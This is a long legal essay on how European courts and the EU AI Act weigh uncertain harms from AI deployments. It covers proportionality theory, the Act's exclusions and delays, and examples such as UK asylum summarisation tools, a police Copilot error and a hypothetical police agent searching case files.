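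When a state wants to deport someone who may face torture, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether there are substantial grounds for believing that the person faces a real risk of it. If there are, the state may not deport them, however dangerous they are, because the ban on torture allows no balancing. A probability well below certainty therefore bars deportation just as proof would, whereas a formula that weights harm by its probability would discount it.

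### The precautionary principle

In EU law, the precautionary principle lets authorities act against a serious risk before science has established it. The EU treaties require environmental policy to follow the principle, and the courts also apply it to health and food safety.

The leading case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to animals to make them grow faster. The EU banned it as a feed additive in 1998 because bacteria might become resistant and spread to people, although its own scientific committee thought the evidence did not justify a ban. Pfizer, the manufacturer, sued and lost in 2002. The EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) held that the authorities did not have to wait for conclusive proof or for anyone to fall ill, but they did need some scientific support for the risk and could not act on a purely hypothetical one.

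The formula gives much the same answer. If the ban's burden on Pfizer was certain and moderate (2), and the danger to health was serious but only plausible (4 × 1/2 = 2), there is a stalemate and the legislature may choose. If the danger had been merely "not evidently false", its weight would have been 1 (4 × 1/4) and the ban would have been disproportionate.

Precaution usually helps an authority that wants to restrict someone else's risky activity. A person who objects to an authority's own software instead needs a rule that requires the authority to hold back. Nature conservation law has such a rule. In a 2004 case about cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea, the EU Court of Justice held that authorities may permit an activity in a protected area only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains that it is harmless to the site.

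Neither Article 8 ECHR nor Article 52(1) of the Charter contains a rule for weighing uncertain harms. The European Court of Human Rights came closest to one in 2009, in a case about a Romanian gold mine whose cyanide had spilled into rivers. A father who lived nearby could not prove that the pollution had made his son's asthma worse. The judges still found a violation of Article 8, because there was a serious risk to health and the state had not assessed it properly. They referred to the precautionary principle but enforced a duty to investigate. For software, such a duty would help claimants more than a ban on anything uncertain, because it would produce the evidence needed to weigh the harm.

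The EU Court of Justice might not weigh an uncertain harm at all. Matthias Klatt, a legal philosopher who defends proportionality, complains in the University of Graz's *What is proportional* that the court often skips balancing, the last step of the review.

### Can anyone multiply a right by one half?

Many legal philosophers reject the whole approach. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote that weighing takes place "either arbitrarily or unreflectively", because there are no rational standards for it. Others add that the two sides have no common unit. Alexy himself illustrates this objection by saying that an insult and an order to pay 12,000 marks have even less in common than apples and oranges.

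Alexy replies that a court compares how much the insult and the money each matter under the constitution, rather than comparing them directly. Judges who argue about the right answer to that question already share a point of view.

In his 2014 restatement, *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, Alexy describes what critics call incommensurability as simply disagreement from that shared point of view. In *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity*, Ríos Carrillo also thinks proportionality can survive the objection, but faults both its defenders and its critics.

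Alexy's reply is convincing for ranking, since people can agree without any unit of measurement that humiliating a disabled man is worse than teasing him. It is much weaker for uncertain harm, because there the formula multiplies the grade of harm by the reliability of the evidence. Gorzoni defends the grades as an ordinal scale, but a scale that gives only an order cannot define half of "serious". Equating a serious harm backed by plausible evidence with a moderate harm backed by reliable evidence is a further, contestable moral judgement. Alexy concedes that legal argument is only "analogous" to a quotient.

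Critics also complain that the numbers hide this kind of judgement. Stavros Tsakyrakis accused proportionality of pretending to be "totally extraneous to any moral reasoning". In *Total Freedom*, he suggests that judges like the test because it eases their anxiety about their own legitimacy. Grégoire Webber argues in *Proportionality, Balancing, and the Cult of Constitutional Rights Scholarship* (2015) that proportionality conceals more than it reveals.

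Alexy answers that every number stands for a proposition, such as "this interference is serious", which a judge has to defend with moral and legal arguments. The formula shows which propositions need defending. Alexy quotes the remark by Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, that balancing brings "order into legal thought". Kai Möller, who has criticised Alexy's theory, likewise treats balancing as moral argument in *"Balancing as reasoning" and the problems of legally unaided adjudication*.

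Francisco Urbina's 2017 book against proportionality, reviewed by Mathews (2021), attacks both versions of balancing. He argues that producing the greatest total of rights and interests requires a common scale that does not exist, and that open moral reasoning leaves the judge without legal guidance. The second objection is harder to answer, and it matters most where precedents are scarce, as they are for new technology. But if judges have to state how serious a harm is and how good the evidence for it is, an appeal court can check those findings.

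Some criticism of Alexy's theory may not apply to the courts, since *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that the theory does not represent how the German Constitutional Court applies the proportionality test. *Una vez más*, a Spanish-language article, accepts both of his laws of balancing but rejects his formula, because the laws only limit a decision-maker's discretion and do not determine which side should win.

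Tsakyrakis's deeper worry is that rights lose their priority and become one interest among many. Alexy points to the doubling scale, on which a right gains strength faster as the interference gets worse. He also accepts that a constitution can settle a question outright, as Germany's does by abolishing the death penalty, and that judges may not then weigh it again. *Constitutional Proportionality and Moral Deontology* (2021) concludes that the charge that proportionality ignores rights is misplaced, but that the test still leaves judges room to be arbitrary.

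This criticism applies better to the rule for stalemates. If the two sides weigh the same, the state may go ahead, so a serious interference with a right needs only an equally serious reason. Someone who thinks rights have priority would expect courts to decide ties in favor of the right. In the benefits example, that change alone would stop the office as soon as the harm became plausible.

### Thin probabilities and scattered harm

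A laboratory could test London's facial recognition software by counting how often it matched the wrong face, because the software does the same task every time. But users can ask a general-purpose model to do almost anything. Mukundan and colleagues argue that nobody can justify a probability distribution for such open-ended use, since what people type depends on their own choices, the model's earlier answers and the design of the interface. An average benchmark score therefore guarantees little about the next case.

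In one study, doctors assessed 888 chatbot answers to patients' questions. Depending on the chatbot, between 5% and 13% were unsafe, but the study does not estimate how often patients get such answers in ordinary use. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, suggest working through possible deployments one by one, and note that the most powerful general-purpose models have far more of them than a system built for one purpose. A list of scenarios shows what could go wrong but not how likely it is.

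On Alexy's scale, many claims of harm from such models would get 1/2 or 1/4, and so would many claimed benefits, because they depend on the same unpredictable use. A judge who discounts the harms the claimant alleges but not the benefits the government claims has applied the formula to only one side. An authority can improve its position by limiting the model to a narrow task, for which it can collect representative cases and measure both errors and gains.

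The formula also does not specify whether intensity measures the harm to each person or the combined harm to everyone affected. In Bridges, the Court of Appeal refused to add up negligible effects on many people, while German judges treat the number of people affected as part of severity. A measure with a moderate benefit (2) passes if the court weighs only the light harm to each person (1), but fails if the court regards the combined effect on a million people as serious (4).

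The number of people affected also changes how certain the harm looks. Suppose the benefits office runs a million files through its model, and one time in 10,000 an invented fact causes someone to lose their payments. Any one applicant can show only a remote risk, which a court might give a reliability of 1/4. For the whole group, it is practically certain that around 100 people will lose their money, so the reliability is 1. If the harm is serious and the benefit is moderate and reliable, the ratio of harm to benefit is 1/2 for the single applicant and 2 for the group.

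This assumes that the errors are independent. If they come from one hidden flaw, there might instead be a 1% chance that 10,000 people lose their payments in the same week. The expected number is still 100, but the harm will probably never happen. A court that discounts it for that reason would let the office go ahead.

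## Which AI deployments does product regulation leave out?

A court can weigh an uncertain harm only after somebody sues. Under product regulation, legislators decide in advance which uses look dangerous, and companies must reduce the risks before they sell anything. The main example is the EU's AI Act of 2024. It does not apply to military and intelligence uses, probably does not cover models that a developer keeps to itself, and places few requirements on systems whose purpose is not on its list of high-risk uses. The duties for listed uses start in December 2027 at the earliest.

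### What the Act requires

The Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop an AI system or model and put it on the market or into service, and deployers, such as a bank or a police force, who use it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the text as it has stood since July 2026.

Article 5 bans a short list of practices, including using AI to manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm, to predict that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile, or to build face databases by scraping the internet or CCTV footage. Most of the bans have applied since February 2025. A newer ban, on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

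The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some are parts of products that already need outside safety certification, such as medical devices. The others serve a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Their providers must manage risks, check training data for bias, test the system and document all of this.

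In seven of the eight high-risk areas in Annex III of the EU AI Act, the provider checks its own compliance, with no outside body involved (Article 43(2)). Only biometric systems may need an independent assessment, which the provider can avoid by following official technical standards. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", but the provider makes that judgement. Nobody has to show that an authority needs the system or that a less intrusive method would fail.

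The EU's rules on live facial recognition are an exception because they include a proportionality test. Police may use it in public places only to look for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an attack, or to find someone suspected of a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass a law allowing it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use as necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. The approving body must consider the seriousness, probability and scale of the consequences for everyone concerned, whereas the English judges in Bridges refused to add up small effects on many people. Theft is not on the list of crimes, so many of London's hotspot deployments would be illegal in an EU country.

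The Act's legal basis helps explain why it contains few such tests. As Lewis and colleagues point out, the EU relied on its powers over data protection and the internal market. Apart from privacy, the Charter rights therefore appear mainly as public interests that can justify restricting trade in AI systems. For example, a regulator who restricts a product to protect freedom of expression may have to show that the restriction on trade is proportionate.

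General-purpose models have separate rules. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold meant to identify the most capable models. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft (Articles 51 to 55). The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

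### Military, intelligence and police use

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies regardless of who operates the system, so it covers a contractor that analyses messages for an intelligence service as well as the service itself. Legislators had little choice about excluding national security, because the EU treaties leave it to member states.

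The exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. According to Recital 24, part of the Act's preamble, a system built for the army comes under the Act if somebody also uses it for law enforcement or civilian work. The Act could therefore regulate the interior ministry's use of a model but not the defence ministry's use of the same model. The ECHR has no such general exclusion, although courts find it particularly difficult to review security services.

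Police forces are inside the Act, with exceptions:

- Retrospective facial recognition needs approval from a court or a binding administrative authority, at the latest within 48 hours. Police need none to identify a suspect for the first time from objective facts directly linked to the offence (Article 26(10)).
- In an emergency, police may start using a high-risk system before its certification is complete and request permission during or after the use (Article 46(2)).
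- Police and migration authorities register their systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see (Article 49(4)).
- The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system does not cover systems that the law authorises for detecting crime, unless the public uses them to report it (Article 50(1)).

If the Vienna police had facts tying a protester to an offence, the first exception might have covered their comparison of his photograph, but Austria's data protection authority ruled against them. The AI Act leaves data protection law in force, so a police force can comply with the Act and still break data protection law.

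### Models that never reach the market

A developer can use a new model for its own work, such as writing code or designing the next model, without supplying it to anyone else. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on providers who place them on the market, which means supplying them for distribution or use in a commercial activity. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model's release, apart from tests in real-world conditions.

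Under Recital 97, the duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that screened job applicants with an unreleased model would not be exempt, because screening affects the applicants' rights. A company that used the model only to speed up its research could argue that it is exempt, even though theft of the model or loss of control over it would be dangerous whether or not the company had sold access to it.

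The Act can arguably be read more widely. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale, and Article 52 requires notification within two weeks of the developer learning that a model will cross the threshold. A developer that plans to sell a model in the EU therefore has to think about its risks before release. But a developer that never sells the model is hard to call a provider, since the definition requires placing a model on the market. And a developer that uses its model only in California, with no effects in Europe, is outside the Act's territorial scope.

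### Uses that are not on the list

The Act does not cover some simple software. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output, and recital 12 excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. BOSCO, the Spanish program that checks who qualifies for cheaper electricity, is probably excluded for that reason. SyRI might have been too, if it was the simple decision tree the Dutch state described. Human rights law does not make this distinction, since a crude points system can intrude on private life as much as a sophisticated one.

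Other systems are left out because of their purpose. Recital 59 says that software tax and customs authorities use for administrative proceedings does not count as high-risk law enforcement software. The risk profiling of Slovak businesses from their till receipts, which Slovakia's Constitutional Court found unconstitutional, would therefore not be high-risk under that heading. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas (Article 7).

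Under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, a system with a listed high-risk use is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. The provider makes this assessment itself, but it must register the system and show a regulator its reasoning on request. Systems that profile individuals cannot use the exemption.

*When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes a tool that the British Home Office used from 2015 to 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officials examined the higher-risk groups more closely. When campaigners sued, the Home Office replied that the tool allocated applications and did not decide them. It withdrew the tool before a court could rule. The profiling rule should cover a similar tool in the EU, but Palmiotto argues more broadly that legal categories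 fit poorly when software influences officials' decisions without replacing the officials.

General-purpose tools raise a further problem because classification depends on the purpose the provider intended. A chatbot for office work is not a high-risk system, but if a benefits office starts using it to judge eligibility, it becomes one under Article 25 and the office takes on the provider's duties. This works if the office formally decides to use the chatbot that way, but less well if individual caseworkers begin pasting in files without telling anyone. Other government uses, such as drafting legislation or planning which restaurants to inspect, are not on any list.

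### The Digital Omnibus and systems already in use

In 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules before they started to apply. The European Parliament adopted the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June, and it took effect on 27 July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement the regulation's most consequential change.

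| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Parts of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay also leaves more existing systems outside the rules. Under Article 111(2), the rules apply to a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service at the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer that installs recruitment software in November 2027 may never have to comply if the design stays much the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. These provisions already covered older systems, and the delay extends them to systems introduced over another sixteen months.

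Critics of the delay include people who want less regulation as well as people who want more. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and thinks the Omnibus made only cosmetic changes while giving Brussels more time. Companies that have already prepared for the Act gain little from the delay, and people assessed by these systems wait longer for its protections.

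The postponement does not cover the bans or the duties on general-purpose models. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with those duties.

### Who must assess the impact on rights?

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. This assessment comes closest to the questions a court asks, but few deployers have to do it. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary employer that uses software to choose whom to hire or dismiss, or any system for critical infrastructure. Systems outside Annex III need no assessment either.

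The deployer must describe:

- how it will use the system;
- for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks to them;
- how humans will oversee it;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The list omits most of the proportionality test. A deployer need not justify its aim, consider less intrusive methods or weigh the benefits against the risks. The older data protection impact assessment does require deployers to assess necessity and proportionality, but only for the handling of personal data. A well-run authority would probably address these points in both documents, since it might have to argue them in court.

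The fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27 of the EU AI Act also has light consequences. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, but does not need its approval. Most public bodies must put a summary in the EU database, but police forces leave it out of their entries. The Act's list of breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million includes deployers' other duties but not Article 27, so each member state decides the penalty.

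The Omnibus moved the start of the Article 27 duty to 2 December 2027 and lets deployers copy or refer to parts of their data protection assessment where the two overlap. It did not change who must comply or the six required items. Cross-references avoid duplicate work, but they may also encourage authorities to treat rights as a matter of data protection, when a benefits system can reduce people's income or harm their dignity without misusing any data.

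On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments. According to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and deployers will have to use the final version. People can comment until 15 January 2027. The questionnaire follows the structure of Article 27, so it is unlikely to add a full proportionality test. It may still settle what counts as an adequate answer, which matters because, as Lewis and colleagues observe, earlier methods mostly dealt with one right or a few related ones at a time.

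Popescu Ljungholm (2026), in *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making*, wants the duty to cover all high-risk commercial deployments. This would add employers, perhaps the largest omission, but not military systems or unreleased models, which the Act excludes entirely.

### How the Code of Practice treats rights

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter on safety and security the clearest statement so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers.

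The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, explains that signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they list possible systemic risks. But these risks need full assessment only if the developer judges them to be systemic.

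This was a partial concession to critics of the March draft. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the draft put discrimination and privacy on an optional list. A joint letter from civil society groups, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), complained that it included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis".

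The dispute is over how to read the Act's definition of systemic risk, which must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. On a narrow reading, discrimination does not qualify, because weaker models discriminate too, whereas only a very capable one could help someone design a weapon. On a wider reading, discrimination can qualify, because the definition expressly mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, and a biased model that thousands of organisations build on will spread its bias further than a single flawed product. The narrow reading explains the four compulsory risks well, but it explains less well why the legislators mentioned fundamental rights.

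A better list would still leave a gap because the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers models, not the systems people build with them. A developer can test how often its model outputs made-up facts, but has no say in whether a benefits office should rely on the model.

### A treaty with similar exclusions, and the US approach

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law that non-European states can join. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the UK and the United States were among the first signatories. It requires states to scale their measures to the severity and probability of the harm, provide remedies, assess risks and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

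The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a state may either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, though these must still respect international human rights law. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. The AI Act's research exclusion has no such condition.

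These duties take effect only after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, ratify the convention, and they then bind only the states that have ratified it. The convention has no court and relies on reports from the parties and a conference where they meet. A claimant in Strasbourg would still have to rely on the ECHR, although the judges could cite the convention as evidence of what European states have accepted.

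The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. The federal government relies largely on developers' voluntary commitments, which a person harmed by a model cannot enforce. Some states, including California, have passed their own laws.

### What each body of law covers

| Deployment | Product rules (EU AI Act) | Human-rights law in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police | Banned, with exceptions that need approval | Yes, as in Bridges and Glukhin |
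| Welfare-fraud scoring | Probably high-risk from December 2027, if it counts as AI; existing public systems by August 2030 | Yes, as in SyRI |
| Tax risk scoring | Mostly outside the list | Yes, as in the Slovak case |
| Ministry using a chatbot to summarise files | Usually outside the list | Yes, if it affects someone's rights |
| Intelligence analysis with a frontier model | Excluded | Yes in principle, but hard to review |
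| Military use | Excluded | Partly, depending on where and how |
| Recruitment software in a private company | High-risk from December 2027, without a rights assessment | Only indirectly |
| Public release of a frontier model | Duties on systemic risk | Only indirectly |
| Model used only inside its developer | Largely outside | Only indirectly |

Product rules and human-rights law have opposite weaknesses. Human-rights law covers nearly everything states do but hardly covers private companies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) notes that the Charter does not turn every private business decision into a claim. How far a state must regulate companies to protect people's rights is a separate question. The AI Act applies directly to companies, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices.

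Defenders of product regulation can also point out that it applies before anyone suffers harm. The ruling that South Wales Police should have checked their software for bias came three years after they first used it. Under Article 10 of the Act, the provider would have to examine its training data for bias before selling such software. Most of the Act's bans also took effect across the EU on a single day.

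Product regulation also does not need a claimant. People seldom sue over risk scores they never hear about, such as SyRI's. A regulator can open an investigation without waiting for a victim, and the Act lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to the regulator.

These advantages depend on the regulator. Popescu Ljungholm argues that supervisory authorities lack the technical training and resources to check complex systems. Under self-certification, a regulator may first examine a system only after a complaint or an incident, not much earlier than a court would. Public authorities also have less reason to fear fines than companies, because Article 99(8) lets each member state decide to what extent its own authorities can be fined.

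## Could a court review a government's use of a frontier model?

European courts could review most government uses of a frontier model under the rules they already apply to police databases and facial recognition. The ECHR binds public authorities whatever software they use, and unlike the AI Act, it has no exclusion for national security. But the rulings so far concerned software with a defined task, and a general-purpose model is harder to assess because it can perform many different tasks on the same files.

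### What do governments already use?

Britain's asylum system is the best-documented example. Home Office caseworkers use two tools built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, and Asylum Policy Search answers questions from official documents about the applicant's country. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) dates the full launch of the search tool to July 2025 and of the summaries to April 2026. Alsherif works for the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants both tools suspended.

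The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that decision-makers spend a lot of time analysing transcripts and looking for country information, and that the tools should speed this up. Specialists checked every summary in the pilot before caseworkers saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to the Home Office's ministerial answer *Asylum*. Of the people who used the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them.

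OpenAI has since released much more capable models, so the asylum tools no longer run on a frontier model. The legal questions would be the same if the Home Office switched to a newer one.

Police officers also use general-purpose models, and sometimes make mistakes with them. In October 2025 West Midlands Police wrote a report for Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises on public events, about a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force had not used AI, then admitted in a letter that the error came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant (Al-Monitor, *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*, 2026).

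Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, found in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that the force had not properly validated all its material. Cooke listed seven other inaccuracies in the force's report and attributed none of them to AI. The invented match did not cause the ban on visiting fans, which the group had advised eight days earlier. But the group's chair had intended to rely on the report when reconsidering that advice.

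Several British forces are also buying platforms with AI built in. According to EMSOU, a police unit for the East Midlands, the Project Nectar pilot uses Palantir's Foundry software to combine data from many sources for officers in a single view, and can summarise and translate it with AI. Documents disclosed to Liberty Investigates show that the Bedfordshire version starts with data from nine forces and that the police hope to extend it nationally. Colbert and Chowdhury (2026), in *Palantir*, count six forces that have processed data with the company's software, at a cost of £7.8 million since 2023. In May 2026 London's mayor blocked a £50 million contract between Palantir and the Metropolitan Police.

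The official position on police AI has been mixed. In June 2026 the government launched a national centre that it hopes will free up 3,000 officers (IBTimes UK, *PoliceAI*, 2026). By October, forces in England and Wales had been told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements (Thorne, *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, 2026). That month, the police watchdog was investigating a senior Derbyshire detective over the alleged use of Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases (TechSpot, *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions*, 2026).

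The law in the German state of Hesse already allows AI in police data analysis. GFF (2026) objects that the federal interior ministry's draft bills would let federal police use private tools such as Palantir's and pass police data to companies for AI training.

Much less is public about how welfare offices, intelligence services and armed forces use frontier models. NATO announced in 2025 that its military command had bought Palantir's Maven Smart System, which uses large language models among other kinds of AI.

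### National security is a reason, not an exemption

National security is a legitimate aim under Article 8 ECHR, but an intelligence service that invokes it must still show that its measure has a proper legal basis and is proportionate. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears the court's most important cases, applied this to Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021).

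Campaigners and journalists sued after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for US intelligence, revealed the scale of GCHQ's interception in 2013. GCHQ tapped cables that carry internet traffic and searched the contents with "selectors", such as email addresses. The Court divided this kind of surveillance into four stages: collecting the communications, searching them automatically, having analysts examine the results, and keeping or sharing what the analysts find. It held that the interference becomes more serious at each stage and that the safeguards must run from end to end. National law has to define clearly:

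- the grounds for authorising bulk interception;
- when the service may intercept an individual's communications;
- the procedure for authorisation;
- how analysts select, examine and use the material;
- the precautions for passing it to others;
- how long interception and storage may last, and when the service must delete the material;
- how an independent authority supervises the service, and its powers to deal with breaches;
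- how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and its powers to deal with breaches.

The Court accepted bulk interception in principle and gave states a wide margin of appreciation in deciding whether they need it, but a narrower one in running it. Britain still lost because a minister rather than an independent body issued the warrants, warrant applications did not name the categories of selectors, and analysts could use selectors linked to a particular person without prior internal authorisation.

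The Court examined quality of law and necessity together, so the ruling does not fit neatly under either ground. Critics thought it conceded too much. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, who partly dissented, warned that it opened the gates to an electronic "Big Brother" in Europe. Britain had already replaced the statute, so the judgment mainly set standards for later laws.

An intelligence service that used a frontier model to go through intercepted messages would have to meet the same standards, but the four stages would no longer fit well. The Court assumed that software filters messages crudely and people read the few that remain. A model can read and summarise every message before an analyst sees any of them. A court that treated this as mere filtering would underestimate the intrusion, which in substance resembles examination.

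### Where review gives way

How wide the margin is matters most in cases about foreign policy and defence, where judges are reluctant to question a minister's view of what the country needs. Judges find it easier to ask whether an independent body approved the measure. Governments have therefore lost surveillance cases more often because safeguards were missing than because the surveillance itself was unnecessary.

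Secrecy weakens review even when a court has full powers. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal can hear a complaint from someone who only suspects they are under surveillance, and it can examine secret documents. The European Court of Human Rights has praised it for this. But the claimant may never see those documents, and so cannot point out errors, such as a model confusing two people with the same name.

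In an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, Article 15 ECHR lets a state suspend some rights, including Article 8 but not the ban on torture, as far as the situation strictly requires. A court can still review whether the state went too far. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain suspended part of the right to liberty so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. The House of Lords accepted that there was an emergency, but ruled in 2004 that the detention was disproportionate and discriminatory because Britain did not detain British suspects who posed the same threat.

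The ECHR protects people within a state's "jurisdiction", which usually means its territory. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the British government argued that two people living abroad could not complain about interception by its agencies. The Court disagreed because the agencies had intercepted and searched the communications in Britain. Someone in Brazil could therefore rely on Article 8 if a model in Britain analysed their messages.

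Whether a court could review a model's use in military operations abroad is less certain. In 2021 the Court held that Russia did not have jurisdiction over the area of active fighting during its 2008 war with Georgia. In 2025 it held that Russian attacks in Ukraine fell within Russia's jurisdiction. A challenge to a model that helps choose targets would depend on which ruling a court considered closer to the case, and on how far the law of war shapes the right to life in combat.

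### A police force lets an agent search its files

Suppose an English police force connects a frontier model to all its case files. A detective investigating a series of warehouse fires asks it who might be responsible. The model works as an agent, planning and carrying out its own steps. It searches the files, opens those that look relevant, follows names from one file to another, and writes two pages naming three people, with reasons. The detective decides what to do next. The files cover suspects and convicts, but also victims, witnesses and people who once complained about a noisy neighbour.

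The force would probably argue that there was no interference because it was only reading files it held lawfully. Hesse made that argument in 2023 and lost. The Strasbourg court held in S. and Marper that storage alone is an interference, and in Big Brother Watch it treated searching and examining stored material as further stages of interference. The agent therefore interferes with the rights of everyone whose file it opens, and arguably of everyone whose file it searches.

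Bridges is the main English precedent on quality of law. The force may rely on its own published policy, but the policy must limit officers' discretion. A policy that allowed searches for any "policing purpose" would leave them too much discretion, as did the Bridges watchlist category for anyone about whom the police wanted intelligence. The policy should specify which files the agent may open, for which crimes, and at whose request. In Austria, judging by the Vienna decision on facial recognition, the force would need a specific statute.

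An agent chooses its own search terms, which raises a further problem under Big Brother Watch. The Strasbourg judges required prior authorisation for search terms linked to a particular person. The detective asked about fires and named nobody, but the agent may have searched for dozens of people by name. The force could meet this standard by requiring an officer's approval before the agent searches for a new name. The force could also argue that the standard covers intercepted messages and not its own records, and a court might accept that.

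The legitimate aim is easy. S. and Marper accepted the prevention and detection of crime without much discussion, and so would any court here.

The SyRI and German rulings set a low bar for suitability. The EU Court of Justice required slightly more in *Ligue des droits humains*, where suitability depended on a properly working human check. The force should pass this step if detectives open the files behind the summary, but the check is worth little if they only copy its conclusions, as West Midlands Police did with the invented match.

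The force's case is weaker on whether it could have used less intrusive means, especially under the British test in Bank Mellat. The detective could have used an ordinary keyword search, or an agent limited to arson and burglary files that excluded victims' and witnesses' records. In S. and Marper, Scotland's narrower DNA rules showed that a milder system was workable, and another force's use of a narrower agent could show the same here. A German court would ask whether the alternative was equally effective, and the force would probably pass that test.

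Whether a use strikes a fair balance depends partly on the country. In Germany, an agent with no limits on data or methods would fall into the most serious category of interference, so police could use it to prevent crimes only where there was an identifiable danger. An English court following Bridges might call the effect negligible for each person whose file the agent merely searched, but that would be hard to say of a rape victim whose statement the agent opened. The files may also contain health data. Kurz and colleagues warn that in Hesse, where psychiatric hospitals must report certain patients to the police, those reports can end up in the police analysis platform.

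The three people named in the summary have a stronger case. In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), the Strasbourg court found a violation because the police had kept entries about a peace campaigner's protests without adequate safeguards. A summary that presents someone as a possible arsonist is more damaging than a record of someone's protests, especially if it stays on file after the detective has rejected it.

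The unrestricted version would therefore probably lose in both countries, most likely on quality of law in England and on fair balance in Germany. A version limited to serious crimes and relevant files, with a record of every search, would have a good chance of surviving in either country. Some uses, such as summarising one file for the officer already in charge of it, would hardly raise a problem.

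### Why a general-purpose agent is harder to review

A court can start from the law or contract, which usually describes what a system is for. Kurz and colleagues argue that Hesse's law does not do even that. Two programs that comply with it could work in fundamentally different ways, because settings, training and updates determine how the software links records and how much weight it gives them. With a frontier model, what the system does also depends on the question a detective asks.

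Existing methods of review handle general-purpose agents poorly. If a court considers everything the law permits, as in Germany, an agent without legal limits looks as intrusive as the most intrusive thing it could do. This usefully encourages legislators to write limits, but the court may also rule against a police force that uses the agent only to find misplaced documents. If a court considers only the use in front of it, as in Bridges, each question put to the agent looks minor, and nobody assesses the combined effect of ten thousand of them.

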